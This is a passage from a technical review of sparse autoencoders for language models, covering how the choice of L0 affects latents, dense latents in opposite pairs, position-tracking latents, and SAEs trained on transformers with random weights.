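Chanin's benchmark audit supports this explanation. It scored 35 SAEs, trained on synthetic data with L0 values from 15 to 45, on how closely their decoder columns matched the true directions and how accurately their latents fired. The match in direction stayed high at a high L0, but in most designs firing accuracy peaked at a particular L0 and then declined. Sparse probing scores generally followed the match in direction more closely. When the probe could use 16 latents per feature, its score had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the match in direction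 and −0.22 with firing accuracy. The probing peak near 200 is therefore better evidence about directions than about when latents fire, and the best L0 may depend on which a researcher needs.

The best L0 also depends on the width of the SAE. The audit's data came from *SynthSAEBench*, whose standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 present on average. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, an L0 of 25 worked well in most designs. A value below 34 is reasonable because these SAEs have room for only a quarter of the features and should not need a latent for every feature present. Choosing L0 well doesn't solve the whole problem, since no SAE had an average F1 above about 0.88 at any L0, while classifiers trained directly on the activations reached 0.97.

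The same benchmark provides a larger-scale test of merging. Strengthening the correlations between features raised the variance explained in all designs except Matryoshka SAEs, where dead latents seemed to interfere. It also slightly lowered F1. This pattern is expected if latents merge correlated features, but the effect was small compared with that of superposition.

A single L0 may not suit every latent, even at a fixed width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, most decoder projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, but a separate group of projections had very large values. They suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others.

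Tokens may also need different numbers of latents. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate the complexity of each input, then sets the number of active latents to match, between a minimum and a maximum. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns how many latents to activate for each input and penalises the SAE if the average exceeds a budget. Someone still has to choose the range or the budget, and a budget that is too small could again reward merging.

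Shi and colleagues make the more basic objection that a merged latent is a mistake only relative to some list of correct features. In synthetic data, the researcher writes that list. A trained network may itself merge correlated features, and a latent that merges them too could then describe the network correctly even if it does not match the list.

The effect of width and L0 partly answers this objection. If adding 64 latents changes what an old latent writes while the network and the text stay the same, the old mixture was not a property of the network alone. But the new, less mixed latent may still not match what the network uses. Showing a match in the stylesheet example would also require evidence that Gemma 2 2B represents "rel" and stylesheet links separately, such as an intervention that changes how the model handles one but not the other.

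## Dense latents in opposite pairs

Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, make up a tiny share of a typical SAE's dictionary, but at least one of them is active on nearly every token. The texts they fire on often have no obvious theme.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated these latents as a defect and published a training penalty that removes them. Three months later, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argued in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) that the latents reflect signals present in the language model on a large share of tokens. But a signal and the latents that encode it can have different origins, and much of the evidence concerns the origin of only one of them.

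### A penalty on frequent firing

Averaged over a batch, the usual JumpReLU penalty of λ per active latent comes to

λ Σ ωᵢ

where ωᵢ is the density of latent i in that batch. Only the sum matters, so one latent that fires on 50% of tokens costs as much as ten that fire on 5% each. Smith and colleagues concluded that dense latents form because they help reconstruction and the penalty does too little to discourage them. Much the same holds for a TopK SAE, where k fixes the sum. Their replacement is

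λ Σ ωᵢ(1 + ωᵢ/ω₀)

where ω₀ sets the density at which the extra term starts to matter. With ω₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens pays only 1% more than before, while one that fires on 50% pays six times as much. They also considered penalising the squared densities alone. But this would charge rare latents almost nothing, and they expected it to push all latents towards a similar density.

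Smith and colleagues tried ω₀ = 0.1 and ω₀ = 0.01 in SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Latents with a density above 10% largely disappeared, and with ω₀ = 0.1 the rest of the distribution hardly changed. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

The effect on interpretability was less clear. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new texts. The team weighted the scores for these predictions by density. Otherwise, an SAE could reconstruct everything with a few hundred unintelligible dense latents and still get an excellent average by filling the rest of its dictionary with latents for specific word pairs. On the weighted scores, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to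 do better than those trained with the ordinary one, although Gated SAEs did best at low L0. The scores also rose with L0 beyond a certain point, which the team could not explain.

Google DeepMind has since used the idea in its main public collection of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. One penalty keeps L0 near a target, and a second acts on dense latents. An aggressive version of the second penalty eliminated every latent with an activation frequency above 10%.

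The ordinary L0 penalty may contribute to dense latents. Someone replying in the comments on *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs* guessed that an L1 penalty would also get rid of them, but the team had not checked. The guess fits the earlier finding that Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, have fewer dense latents.

These results show that an SAE trained on a model's activations need not have latents with densities above 10%, but they don't show what happened to the information those latents carried. Smith and colleagues suspected that their penalty might merely split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to understand. Such a split would lower the penalty without changing L0. With ω₀ = 0.1, one latent with a density of 50% adds 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 to the penalty, in units of λ, while five latents that share its tokens equally add a total of 5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.0.

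A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the note that introduced the penalty, raised the related objection that dense latents might be the axes of a subspace the model uses on most tokens. Splitting them would then move the SAE further from the model's features, even if interpretability scores improved. Members of the team replied that this was plausible and described the penalty as a proof of concept.

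### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. They then found the subspace that the dense latents span, set the activations to zero within it, and trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

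Almost no dense latents formed at either size after the dense subspace was removed, while the comparison SAEs had many more. If training produced dense latents regardless of what the activations contain, new ones should have formed in the remaining dimensions. By contrast, when Nanda excluded the original direction of the almost-silent latents in 2023, they formed along a different one.

The comparison matches the number of latents removed but not the amount of variation removed. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens usually accounts for much more of the variation in the activations than one that fires on 0.1%. If the training objective assigned dense latents to any direction with enough persistent variation, it would also produce none once those directions were removed. The experiment therefore shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but the objective could still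 influence their form. A stricter control would remove non-dense directions that carry the same total variance as the dense ones.

Layer 25 may also be unrepresentative, so the retraining result might not hold in the middle of the model. Sun and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAEs to compare the subspaces that the densest latents span at different layers. Layers 0 to 4 largely shared one subspace and layers 10 to 22 shared another, while the last few layers differed from both. The number of dense latents also rose in the last two layers.

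The overlap between layers is evidence that dense latents come from the activations. Each layer has its own SAE, so agreement between neighbouring layers is hard to explain if training sets dense directions arbitrarily. By contrast, randomly chosen non-dense latents spanned almost perpendicular subspaces at different layers.

Sun and colleagues also counted dense latents during training. The number stabilised within about 100,000 steps, which they took as further evidence that dense latents are not an artefact. This stability makes it unlikely that dense latents are just unfinished, as many of the almost-silent latents seem to have been. But a form of latent that lowers the loss should also appear early and persist, so the stability is only weak evidence about the role of the objective.

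*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop version of the same work, reports that SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. We should expect this if the loss determines the subspace but not the axes. For example, suppose two independent, normally distributed signals have the same variance. Opposite pairs of latents along any two perpendicular axes in their plane use the same number of latents per token and incur the same L1 penalty, so the starting weights can determine which axes the SAE learns.

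Sun and colleagues accept that dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the individual signals in it. If so, the subspace's recurrence is evidence about the activations, but it doesn't justify interpreting each latent separately.

### Why one signal gets two latents

To measure how often dense latents have an opposite partner, Sun and colleagues defined an antipodality score for each latent:

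sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is an encoder row and d is a decoder column. If both cosines are −0.95, for example, the score is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but a separate check found that scores close to 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1.

The score rose strongly with density. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for JumpReLU SAEs on layers 16 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and for TopK SAEs on layer 25 of the same model and layer 11 of GPT-2. According to the workshop version, the two latents in a pair never fire together.

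Dorrell explains the pairs with a model in which all the data lie on one line. Let a be the value of the signal on a token, and let the decoder bias sit at the point t. An ordinary SAE cannot give a latent a negative value, so it needs one latent for values above t and another, with the opposite decoder direction, for values below t:

z₊ = max(a − t, 0) and z₋ = max(t − a, 0)

The reconstruction t + z₊ − z₋ equals a exactly. Only one of the two latents is active at a time, and their values add up to |a − t|. The average L1 penalty is therefore

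λ E|a − t|

Raising t by a small amount ε adds ε to this distance on every token where a is below t and subtracts ε on every token where a is above t. These changes cancel when half the tokens lie on each side of t, so the best t is the median and each latent fires on about half the tokens.

For example, let a take the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 equally often. With t at the median, 3, the average distance is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 7)/5 = 2.2. With t at the mean, 4, it is 2.4. With t at the minimum, 1, a single latent is enough, but its average value is 3.0. The pair with t at the median therefore has a penalty about 27% lower than the single latent's.

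When λ is small, a signal needs only one latent if it is at its minimum on more than half the tokens. For example, suppose a is 0 on 80% of tokens and 5 on the rest. The median is then 0, which is also the minimum, so with the bias there, no token lies below it and a second latent would never activate. The average distance from the bias is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Moving the bias up to 1 would raise this average to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6.

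A single signal needs only two latents, one for each direction along a line, even if it has a small cluster of extreme values like the 10 in the first example. Dorrell had wondered whether such a cluster might need its own latent, but two latents that point the same way and split the activation between them have the same total penalty as one. When Dorrell optimised ten latents on a single signal, only two became active, and their values matched the prediction.

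Unlike many of Dorrell's other results, this one also applies to SAEs with a real encoder. If d is the direction of the line, the encoder rows d and −d, with biases −t and t, produce exactly the values above. The model therefore predicts that the partners have opposite encoder rows as well as opposite decoder columns, and that they never fire together. It also fits the densities of 10% to 50% that Sun and colleagues describe as typical of dense latents. With a larger λ, tokens close to the bias activate neither latent, so both densities fall below 50%.

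The model may also explain why the workshop version found that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias. If a signal's median is far from zero, the bias needs a large component along the signal's line to reach that median. A bias made up mostly of such components would resemble the dense directions.

The derivation assumes an L1 penalty, but the observed pairs came from JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. If only the number of active latents matters, a single latent that is always on counts the same per token as a pair with one member active. A pair can still need fewer active latents on average, because tokens close to the bias need no latent and a pair allows the bias to sit where tokens are most common. Suppose the signal follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the SAE can ignore values within 0.3 of the bias. With the bias at the centre, about 24% of tokens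 need no latent. A single latent would require the bias to be three standard deviations below the centre, and then only 0.3% of tokens would need no latent. A TopK SAE can use the freed slots for other latents.

If the pairs form because latents can't be negative, allowing negative values should remove them. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE that keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values and allows them to be negative. One latent can then represent both directions of an axis, such as positive and negative sentiment, which would otherwise require two latents. Dorrell says that the dense pairs disappear under this rule but gives no measurements.

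Signed latents may make the reconstruction of activations less accurate. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), AbsTopK was less accurate than TopK on both Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. This contradicted earlier results, possibly because the training procedures differed. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead gives each latent separate learned thresholds for positive and negative values, so the number of active latents can vary by token.

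An opposite pair could also come from the network itself. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* stored unrelated features in opposite directions, and an SAE that learned one latent for each feature would describe them correctly. This arrangement suits rare features because they are seldom active together and so seldom cancel each other. But Sun and colleagues found opposite pairs mainly among the densest latents, where unrelated features would cancel most often, so a single signal that can be positive or negative better explains most of these pairs.

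An opposite pair can therefore represent a real feature of the network, a single line that the training method has split into two latents. Someone who looks at only one of them will see a latent that fires on up to half of all tokens, with a cut-off near the median that may play no role in the model's computation. Treating the pair as one signed number avoids reading meaning into that cut-off.

### Density from a large budget

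Dense latents can also form because an SAE uses many latents per token. The densities of all the latents add up to L0, so their average is L0 divided by the number of latents. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512 on GPT-2 small, so its latents had to fire on a quarter of all tokens on average, whatever the activations contained.

More generally, they found that solutions become dense when L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activations, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. Individual latents at k = 512 also matched known concepts less well than latents at lower k. Opposite pairs may explain this. An SAE with one opposite pair along each of 768 perpendicular axes can reconstruct every activation exactly with at most 768 active latents, and each latent fires about half the time. With k = 512, it can reconstruct activations approximately by leaving out the smallest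 values. Almost any set of perpendicular axes works, so these latents reveal very little about the network.

Only about 100 of the 16,384 latents in the Gemma Scope SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B are dense. A budget effect should make a large part of the dictionary dense, so these latents need a different explanation. Lowering k is a simple way to test whether dense latents come from a budget effect.

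Whether dense latents in these SAEs score well depends heavily on the scoring method. Gao and colleagues used token patterns as explanations and checked only whether a latent fired. The SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512 scored well because a pattern that matches nearly every token can correctly predict a latent that fires on nearly every token. Smith and colleagues scored predictions of how strongly a latent fires, and denser latents did worse.

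### What the dense latents respond to

Finding a signal in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for the functions of dense latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents, one for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They described six classes, one of which tracks position in the text. They identified the other five with automatic tests:

| Class | A dense latent belongs if |
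|---|---|
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of its encoder row's length lies in the 10 weakest output directions |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Its firing is predictable from whether the token is a content word, with an AUC above 0.75 |
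| Principal-component | Its cosine with the main axis of variation is above 0.75 |

Among these latents, the nullspace latents have the best evidence for a function. The last step of a language model, the unembedding, turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Some directions have almost no direct effect on these scores but account for a substantial part of the activation's length. At layer 25, 99.6% of latents have less than 0.2 of their encoder row in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Of the remaining 0.4%, 75% are dense, and these make up 40% of the dense latents in the SAE.

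A direction to which the unembedding gives almost no weight can still affect the output through normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the activation by its overall size, so a large component in such a direction shrinks all the others. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, for example, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving both scores reduces this to 73%. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the prediction becomes less certain, as measured by its entropy.

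To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the information along each nullspace latent's direction and measured the change in entropy on 10,000 tokens. Some of these latents had much larger effects than 50 randomly chosen ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest. Removing the direction it shares with its partner, latent 13748, lowered the entropy. The effect shrank substantially when the researchers held the rescaling factor fixed, as expected if the signal works through normalisation. The combined activation of the two latents also correlated strongly with entropy. This is good evidence that the model uses that direction, though other nullspace latents had negligible effects and may carry different signals.

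Context-binding latents occur mainly in the middle layers and fire on long stretches of text. The active latent in an opposite pair often changes when the topic does, and the topics differ from one document to the next. At layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues propose that the pair's direction works like a register that holds the current topic.

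A steering experiment tested this. Gemma 2 2B continued a text three times, once normally and once with the activation pushed towards each member of the pair. Another language model judged which member's earlier passages each continuation resembled. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in that judgement went in the intended direction. For the best-performing pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

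The steering results suggest that these directions affect what the model writes about. The rise in unclear cases is weaker evidence for a register, because it could also occur if the latent stood for one fixed but abstract property, such as being the main topic rather than an aside. In either case, a continuation would usually stay on the subject of its own text and so would rarely resemble passages from other documents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a property.

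Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens that start with the same letter. They affect predictions of the next token, unlike the first-letter latents in the absorption task, which respond to the current one. Layer 25 has 114 alphabet latents, and the 21 that are dense make up 20% of the layer's dense latents. Latent 15287 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Latents for longer beginnings fire less often, such as one for "br" that fires on 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute this range to feature splitting. Alphabet latents are dense only in the last layer, which fits a role in choosing the output. However, the test measures only the decoder's direct effect on token scores.

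In the early layers, many dense latents depend on the type of word. Sun and colleagues compared their firing with the grammatical labels of about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English. Most single categories, such as verbs, predicted firing poorly. Combining nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as "meaningful words" raised the AUC to about 0.8 for many latents. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.8 could mean that 80% of the tokens on which a latent fires are meaningful words and 80% of those on which it is silent are not. The researchers chose this grouping after narrower ones had failed, so the correlation would be more convincing if it held on new text.

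Principal components are the axes along which the activations vary most, and the first few matter most for reconstruction. Sun and colleagues found that one opposite pair of dense latents covers most of the first component, but the other dense latents lie mostly outside the space spanned by the first five. At layer 12, changing L0 or the number of latents neither removed the pair nor produced many more like it. Dense latents therefore don't simply copy the largest axes of variation, although they could still favour a wider set of high-variance directions. Most of the latents that align with the first component have no clear meaning.

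Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. The share seems higher at layer 25, where the nullspace and alphabet classes would together account for about 60% if they barely overlap. But classifying a latent does not always explain it, since some nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy and their role remains unknown.

They suspect that some of the remaining latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but they have no reliable way to distinguish these from truly dense signals. Training with the frequency penalty could help. It might replace a mixture with rarer latents that each have a clear meaning, whereas it should break a signal that is present on most tokens into pieces that make sense only together. Smith and colleagues left open which of these happened in their SAEs.

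## Latents that track position in the text

One class of dense latent in Sun and colleagues' taxonomy tracks a token's position in the text. Position is a good test case because researchers know its exact value for every token, which they don't for topic or tone. They can plot a latent's activation against position and compare the result with what the model represents.

### How position reaches every token

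In its basic form, attention doesn't depend on word order. As *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains, shuffling the input only shuffles the outputs in the same way, so a transformer needs another source of information about order. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector before the first layer. Gemma 2 and most other recent models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by angles proportional to their positions, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the two tokens.

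Rotary embeddings add nothing to the residual stream, but it still encodes absolute position. Haviv and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, recovered absolute position from the hidden layers of models that had no position embeddings. They conjectured that causal attention, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, allows the model to count the preceding tokens. For example, if an attention head spreads its attention evenly and only the first token contributes a distinctive vector v, the head adds v/(i + 1) to the residual stream at position i, counting from 0. This component is v at position 0, v/10 at position 9 and v/100 at position 99, so its size indicates the position, most precisely near the start.

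In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found a similar profile in rotary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Absolute position affected attention most in the first five tokens, about a quarter as much in the next seven, and very little after the first 25. When they removed the causal restriction, 9% to 35% of the effect remained. They attribute this to position information already in the residual stream, where an SAE would also detect it.

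Position is present on every token and changes gradually, whereas SAEs are best suited to features that are absent from most tokens. A pair of dense latents with opposite directions could represent position if it lay along a straight line, but models often place ordered quantities along a curve that winds through several dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of representing such a curve. In "capture", a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole space that contains the curve. In "tiling", each latent covers only part of the curve.

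The sparsity objective can favour tiling even when the model has a single curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, which it does by tracking the number of characters since the last line break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works on several layers at once. Ten of its latents tile the curve, and for most counts, two are active. Using a pair of opposite latents for each of the six dimensions would take 12 latents, with up to six active at once. Tiling uses about as many latents but activates fewer on each token.

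### Distance from a boundary in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues looked for dense latents that track the distance from the start of the input, the paragraph or the sentence. They approximated the start of the paragraph by the last newline and the start of the sentence by the last period. On 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens each, they projected the model's activations onto each latent's decoder direction. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the projection and each distance, which measures how consistently one rises or falls with the other. They counted a latent as a position latent if any of its correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

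Latents that track sentences and paragraphs were prominent before layer 10, while latents that track distance from the start of the input appeared throughout the model. In layer 5, for example, latent 4341 responds to the beginnings of sentences, latent 8680 to the beginnings of paragraphs, and latent 697 to position in the whole context. The cut-off of 0.4 is fairly loose, since a correlation of that size accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, but the position latents formed clear groups of outliers.

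A latent that tracks distance from a newline could be responding to formatting rather than to paragraphs. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding extra line breaks to a text. Latent 8680 kept the same pattern, so they concluded that its direction tracks real paragraph breaks. The test rules out a simple newline counter, but they illustrate it with only one latent.

The researchers used projections instead of latent activations because they suspected that a latent's direction encodes position even when the latent is below its threshold. Their test is therefore mainly evidence about the model. It doesn't show where each latent activates, which depends on the encoder and threshold that the SAE learned.

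The test also misses latents that tile the range of positions, each covering one part of it. If a projection peaks in the middle of the range and falls away equally on both sides, its rank correlation with position is about zero, however precisely it marks the middle. The test covered only dense latents, so it would also have excluded many tiling latents. If position runs from 0 to 127, a latent that covers 16 positions fires on 12.5% of tokens and counts as dense. If the SAE splits those positions evenly between two latents, each fires on 6.25% of tokens and neither counts as dense. Whether position shows up among the dense latents therefore depends partly on how finely the SAE divides it.

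### One latent for two kinds of position

Sentence position and paragraph position are hard to separate because periods and newlines tend to occur together. Sun and colleagues found that latents with a high correlation for periods also tended to have a high correlation for newlines. They classified latents that passed both tests as sentence-tracking, so the number of latents in each class depends partly on that rule.

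Passing both tests doesn't prove that a latent mixes the signals. Suppose that the two distances have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. A latent that tracks sentence position perfectly and ignores paragraphs would still have a correlation of 0.5 with paragraph position, which is above the cut-off. If the distances have equal variance and the latent tracks their sum, its correlation with each is

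√((1 + 0.5)/2) ≈ 0.87

Similar scores on both tests are therefore better evidence of mixing than two scores that merely pass.

Later sentences in a paragraph offer a more direct test, because the distance from the last period resets with each sentence while the distance from the last newline keeps growing. A latent that tracks only sentence position should respond equally to the start of every sentence, while one that combines both distances should respond most strongly to the start of the first sentence in the paragraph and more weakly to the others. Latent 4341 seems to be the second kind. It responds consistently to the beginnings of sentences, and Sun and colleagues note that it is also strongly active on topic sentences, which usually open a paragraph. However, this evidence comes from a single latent, and topic sentences differ from others in more than position.

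Like other dense latents, position latents can span the right subspace without matching the individual signals in it. If s and p are sentence and paragraph position, and f₁ and f₂ are their directions, then

s·f₁ + p·f₂ = ½(s + p)(f₁ + f₂) + ½(s − p)(f₁ − f₂)

Latents for the sum and the difference therefore work equally well, and can even have a lower L1 penalty. If s and p are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and their directions are perpendicular, the penalty is about 3% lower for the sum and the difference. Actual distances aren't normally distributed, and Gemma Scope SAEs don't use an L1 penalty, so this shows only that mixing can lower a sparsity penalty. Sun and colleagues suspect such mixing here, because the sparsity incentive on dense latents is weak.

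### How an SAE divides GPT-2's position embeddings

Nobody knows exactly how Gemma 2 2B represents position. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, avoided this problem by studying the activations that enter the first layer of GPT-2 small. Each activation is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, both stored in the model's weights. The SAE had 24,576 latents and was trained on texts 128 tokens long. Chughtai and Lau could therefore compute every possible input to it by adding each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 token vectors to each of the 128 position vectors.

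Chughtai and Lau averaged each latent's activation over all tokens at each position, and scored the latent by its highest average. Only about 50 latents scored well. These responded to position almost regardless of the token, and almost none of them also responded to particular tokens. The SAE had separated position information from token information almost completely. Chughtai and Lau don't expect such a clean separation in later layers, where attention mixes position with meaning.

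Before the ReLU, the value of a position latent is nearly a sine wave over position. Only one crest rises above zero within the 128-position context, so the latent fires on a single range of positions. Together, the latents cover the whole context. Each of the first few positions has its own latent, sometimes several, while later positions share latents with their neighbours.

This uneven division follows the geometry of the position embeddings, which are more spread out at early positions. At later positions, neighbouring embeddings are so similar that separating them would require very large encoder weights. Suppose two neighbouring position vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99. A latent that projects onto the first vector has a value of 1 there and 0.99 at the neighbour, so a bias that brings the neighbour's value to 0 leaves only 0.01 at the first position. Raising this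 to 1 would require an encoder row 100 times as large, which would also magnify any interference from token vectors. Chughtai and Lau suggest a simpler explanation, that the sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from learning very similar latents.

GPT-2's embedding matrix has a separate vector for each position and doesn't sort positions into groups. The SAE divides them into about 50 ranges, although the spacing of the model's vectors influences this division. A latent that fires on a range of positions is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 treats that range as a unit.

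An experiment in *Dataset Sensitivity in Feature Matching*, a forum post, supports the claim that the positional signal itself comes from the model. In SAEs on GPT-2 small, the average latent activation rises and falls along the context, about twice in most layers. This pattern disappeared when the author set the position embeddings to zero or shuffled them.

The length of the SAE's training texts also affects its position latents. These texts ended at position 128, though nothing in the model changes there. When Chughtai and Lau ran the SAE on longer texts, its position latents fired far beyond the ranges they had covered, and its reconstructions became worse than a random vector of similar length. Other latents failed too, including one that should respond to arrows such as "->" but also fired on "leep" late in the text. Chughtai and Lau note that SAEs on Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings,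 don't seem to have this problem.

### Whether the boundaries move

If the SAE determines where one latent's range ends and the next begins, changing the SAE might move these boundaries. The best evidence is about the SAE's width, but it is conflicting.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into progressively shorter arcs, and each increase in width lowered the loss slightly. A common curved feature could therefore use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. In one simulation with such a feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Position is a candidate for this effect because it is present on every token. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre,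 the loss soon stopped improving and the SAEs didn't divide the circle into arcs. The SAE that Chughtai and Lau studied also shows no sign of position using up an excessive share of latents, since it took up only about 0.2% of them.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the boundaries hardly moved in a real model. In crosscoders of three sizes, the latents for character count covered very similar ranges, which widened as the count grew. The researchers call this division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. They also found three latents that cover roughly the same range, about 20 to 45 characters, but respond differently depending on line length. These results concern characters since a line break, so they may not carry over to token position.

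Even stable boundaries may not affect what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to read the character count after layer 1, and the typical error was about five characters, so the model's own estimate is too imprecise for a sharp boundary between two counts to mean much. The curve as a whole does affect the model's output, since replacing the six-dimensional component for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line.

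The closest evidence on the effect of L0 comes from synthetic data. Bhalla and colleagues mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and line segments, in 128 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs with different values of k. At low k, the SAEs split each shape among unrelated groups of latents. Near k = 4, a compact group of latents captured each shape best, and at high k many redundant latents fired at every point. Changing k alone can therefore change how an SAE divides a continuous signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that SAEs spread concepts such as years and days of the week over more latents than were needed to capture them, but they didn't study token position.

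T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) examined character count in public SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. In each SAE, the 20 latents whose activation varied most with the count peaked at values spread across nearly the whole range from 0 to 149. One latent in the Llama SAE peaked near 62, and one in the Gemma SAE near 69. This kind of tiling therefore recurs in independently trained SAEs. But the three SAEs were trained differently and on different models, so we can't tell from this comparison what determines the boundaries between latents.

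No published study seems to have tested whether the boundaries of token-position latents move with seed, width or L0. Chughtai and Lau predicted that the number of position latents would change predictably with width but didn't test this. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds can produce different but equally valid tilings of the same curve. In a synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues, features that shared a plane reappeared under a new seed only about a quarter of the time, but those features were separate directions, not ranges of a continuous signal.

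How much the seed matters may depend on the shape of the curve. On a perfect circle, rotating all the boundaries between latents together doesn't change the loss, so the starting weights could determine where they fall. Text position has a definite start, and GPT-2's embeddings are more spread out there, which could fix the early boundaries while leaving the later ones free to shift. Researchers could check this easily by training SAEs on GPT-2's embeddings with different seeds, because they can compute every input and compare the latents' ranges directly.

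## Latents found in transformers with random weights

Shuffling GPT-2's position embeddings helped trace a positional pattern to the model. Researchers can also randomise all of a model's weights to find out which latents depend on what it learned. The text, the architecture and the SAE objective stay the same, so if a latent still forms, the test doesn't show which of the three produced it.

### Interpretability scores for randomised models

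Heap and colleagues ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model in which Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, including the token embeddings, with the same mean and variance as the original matrix
- a similar model that keeps the trained embeddings and unembedding
- the model as it stood before its first training step
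- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never has the same vector twice

For each version, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens, k = 32 and 64 latents per residual stream dimension. They then scored the interpretability of 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE.

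As in the work of Smith and colleagues, the scoring is automatic, and a language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, first explains each latent. In the "fuzzing" test, the model then receives texts with some tokens marked. In some texts the marked tokens activate the latent, and in others they don't. The model uses the explanation to judge which texts are marked correctly. The score is an AUC, the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

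On Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained model and the three randomised models overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained and randomised models were also broadly closer to each other in reconstruction quality than either was to the control. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise got high interpretability scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2, although few of its latents recurred across seeds.

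The overlap was weaker in small models such as Pythia-70M, whose randomised versions scored relatively low. One possible reason is that the SAEs on Pythia-70M have only 32,768 latents, too few for one per token in Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000. The SAEs on Pythia-6.9B have 262,144. But when Heap and colleagues varied the SAE width on Pythia-160M from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents, the results changed little, so width is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

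The score also depends weakly on the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with two latents per dimension and k = 4 reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs, but their latents scored about as well.

### Latents that respond to one token

Different kinds of latent can have similar scores. Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated each latent most strongly and used entropy to measure how widely its activation spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

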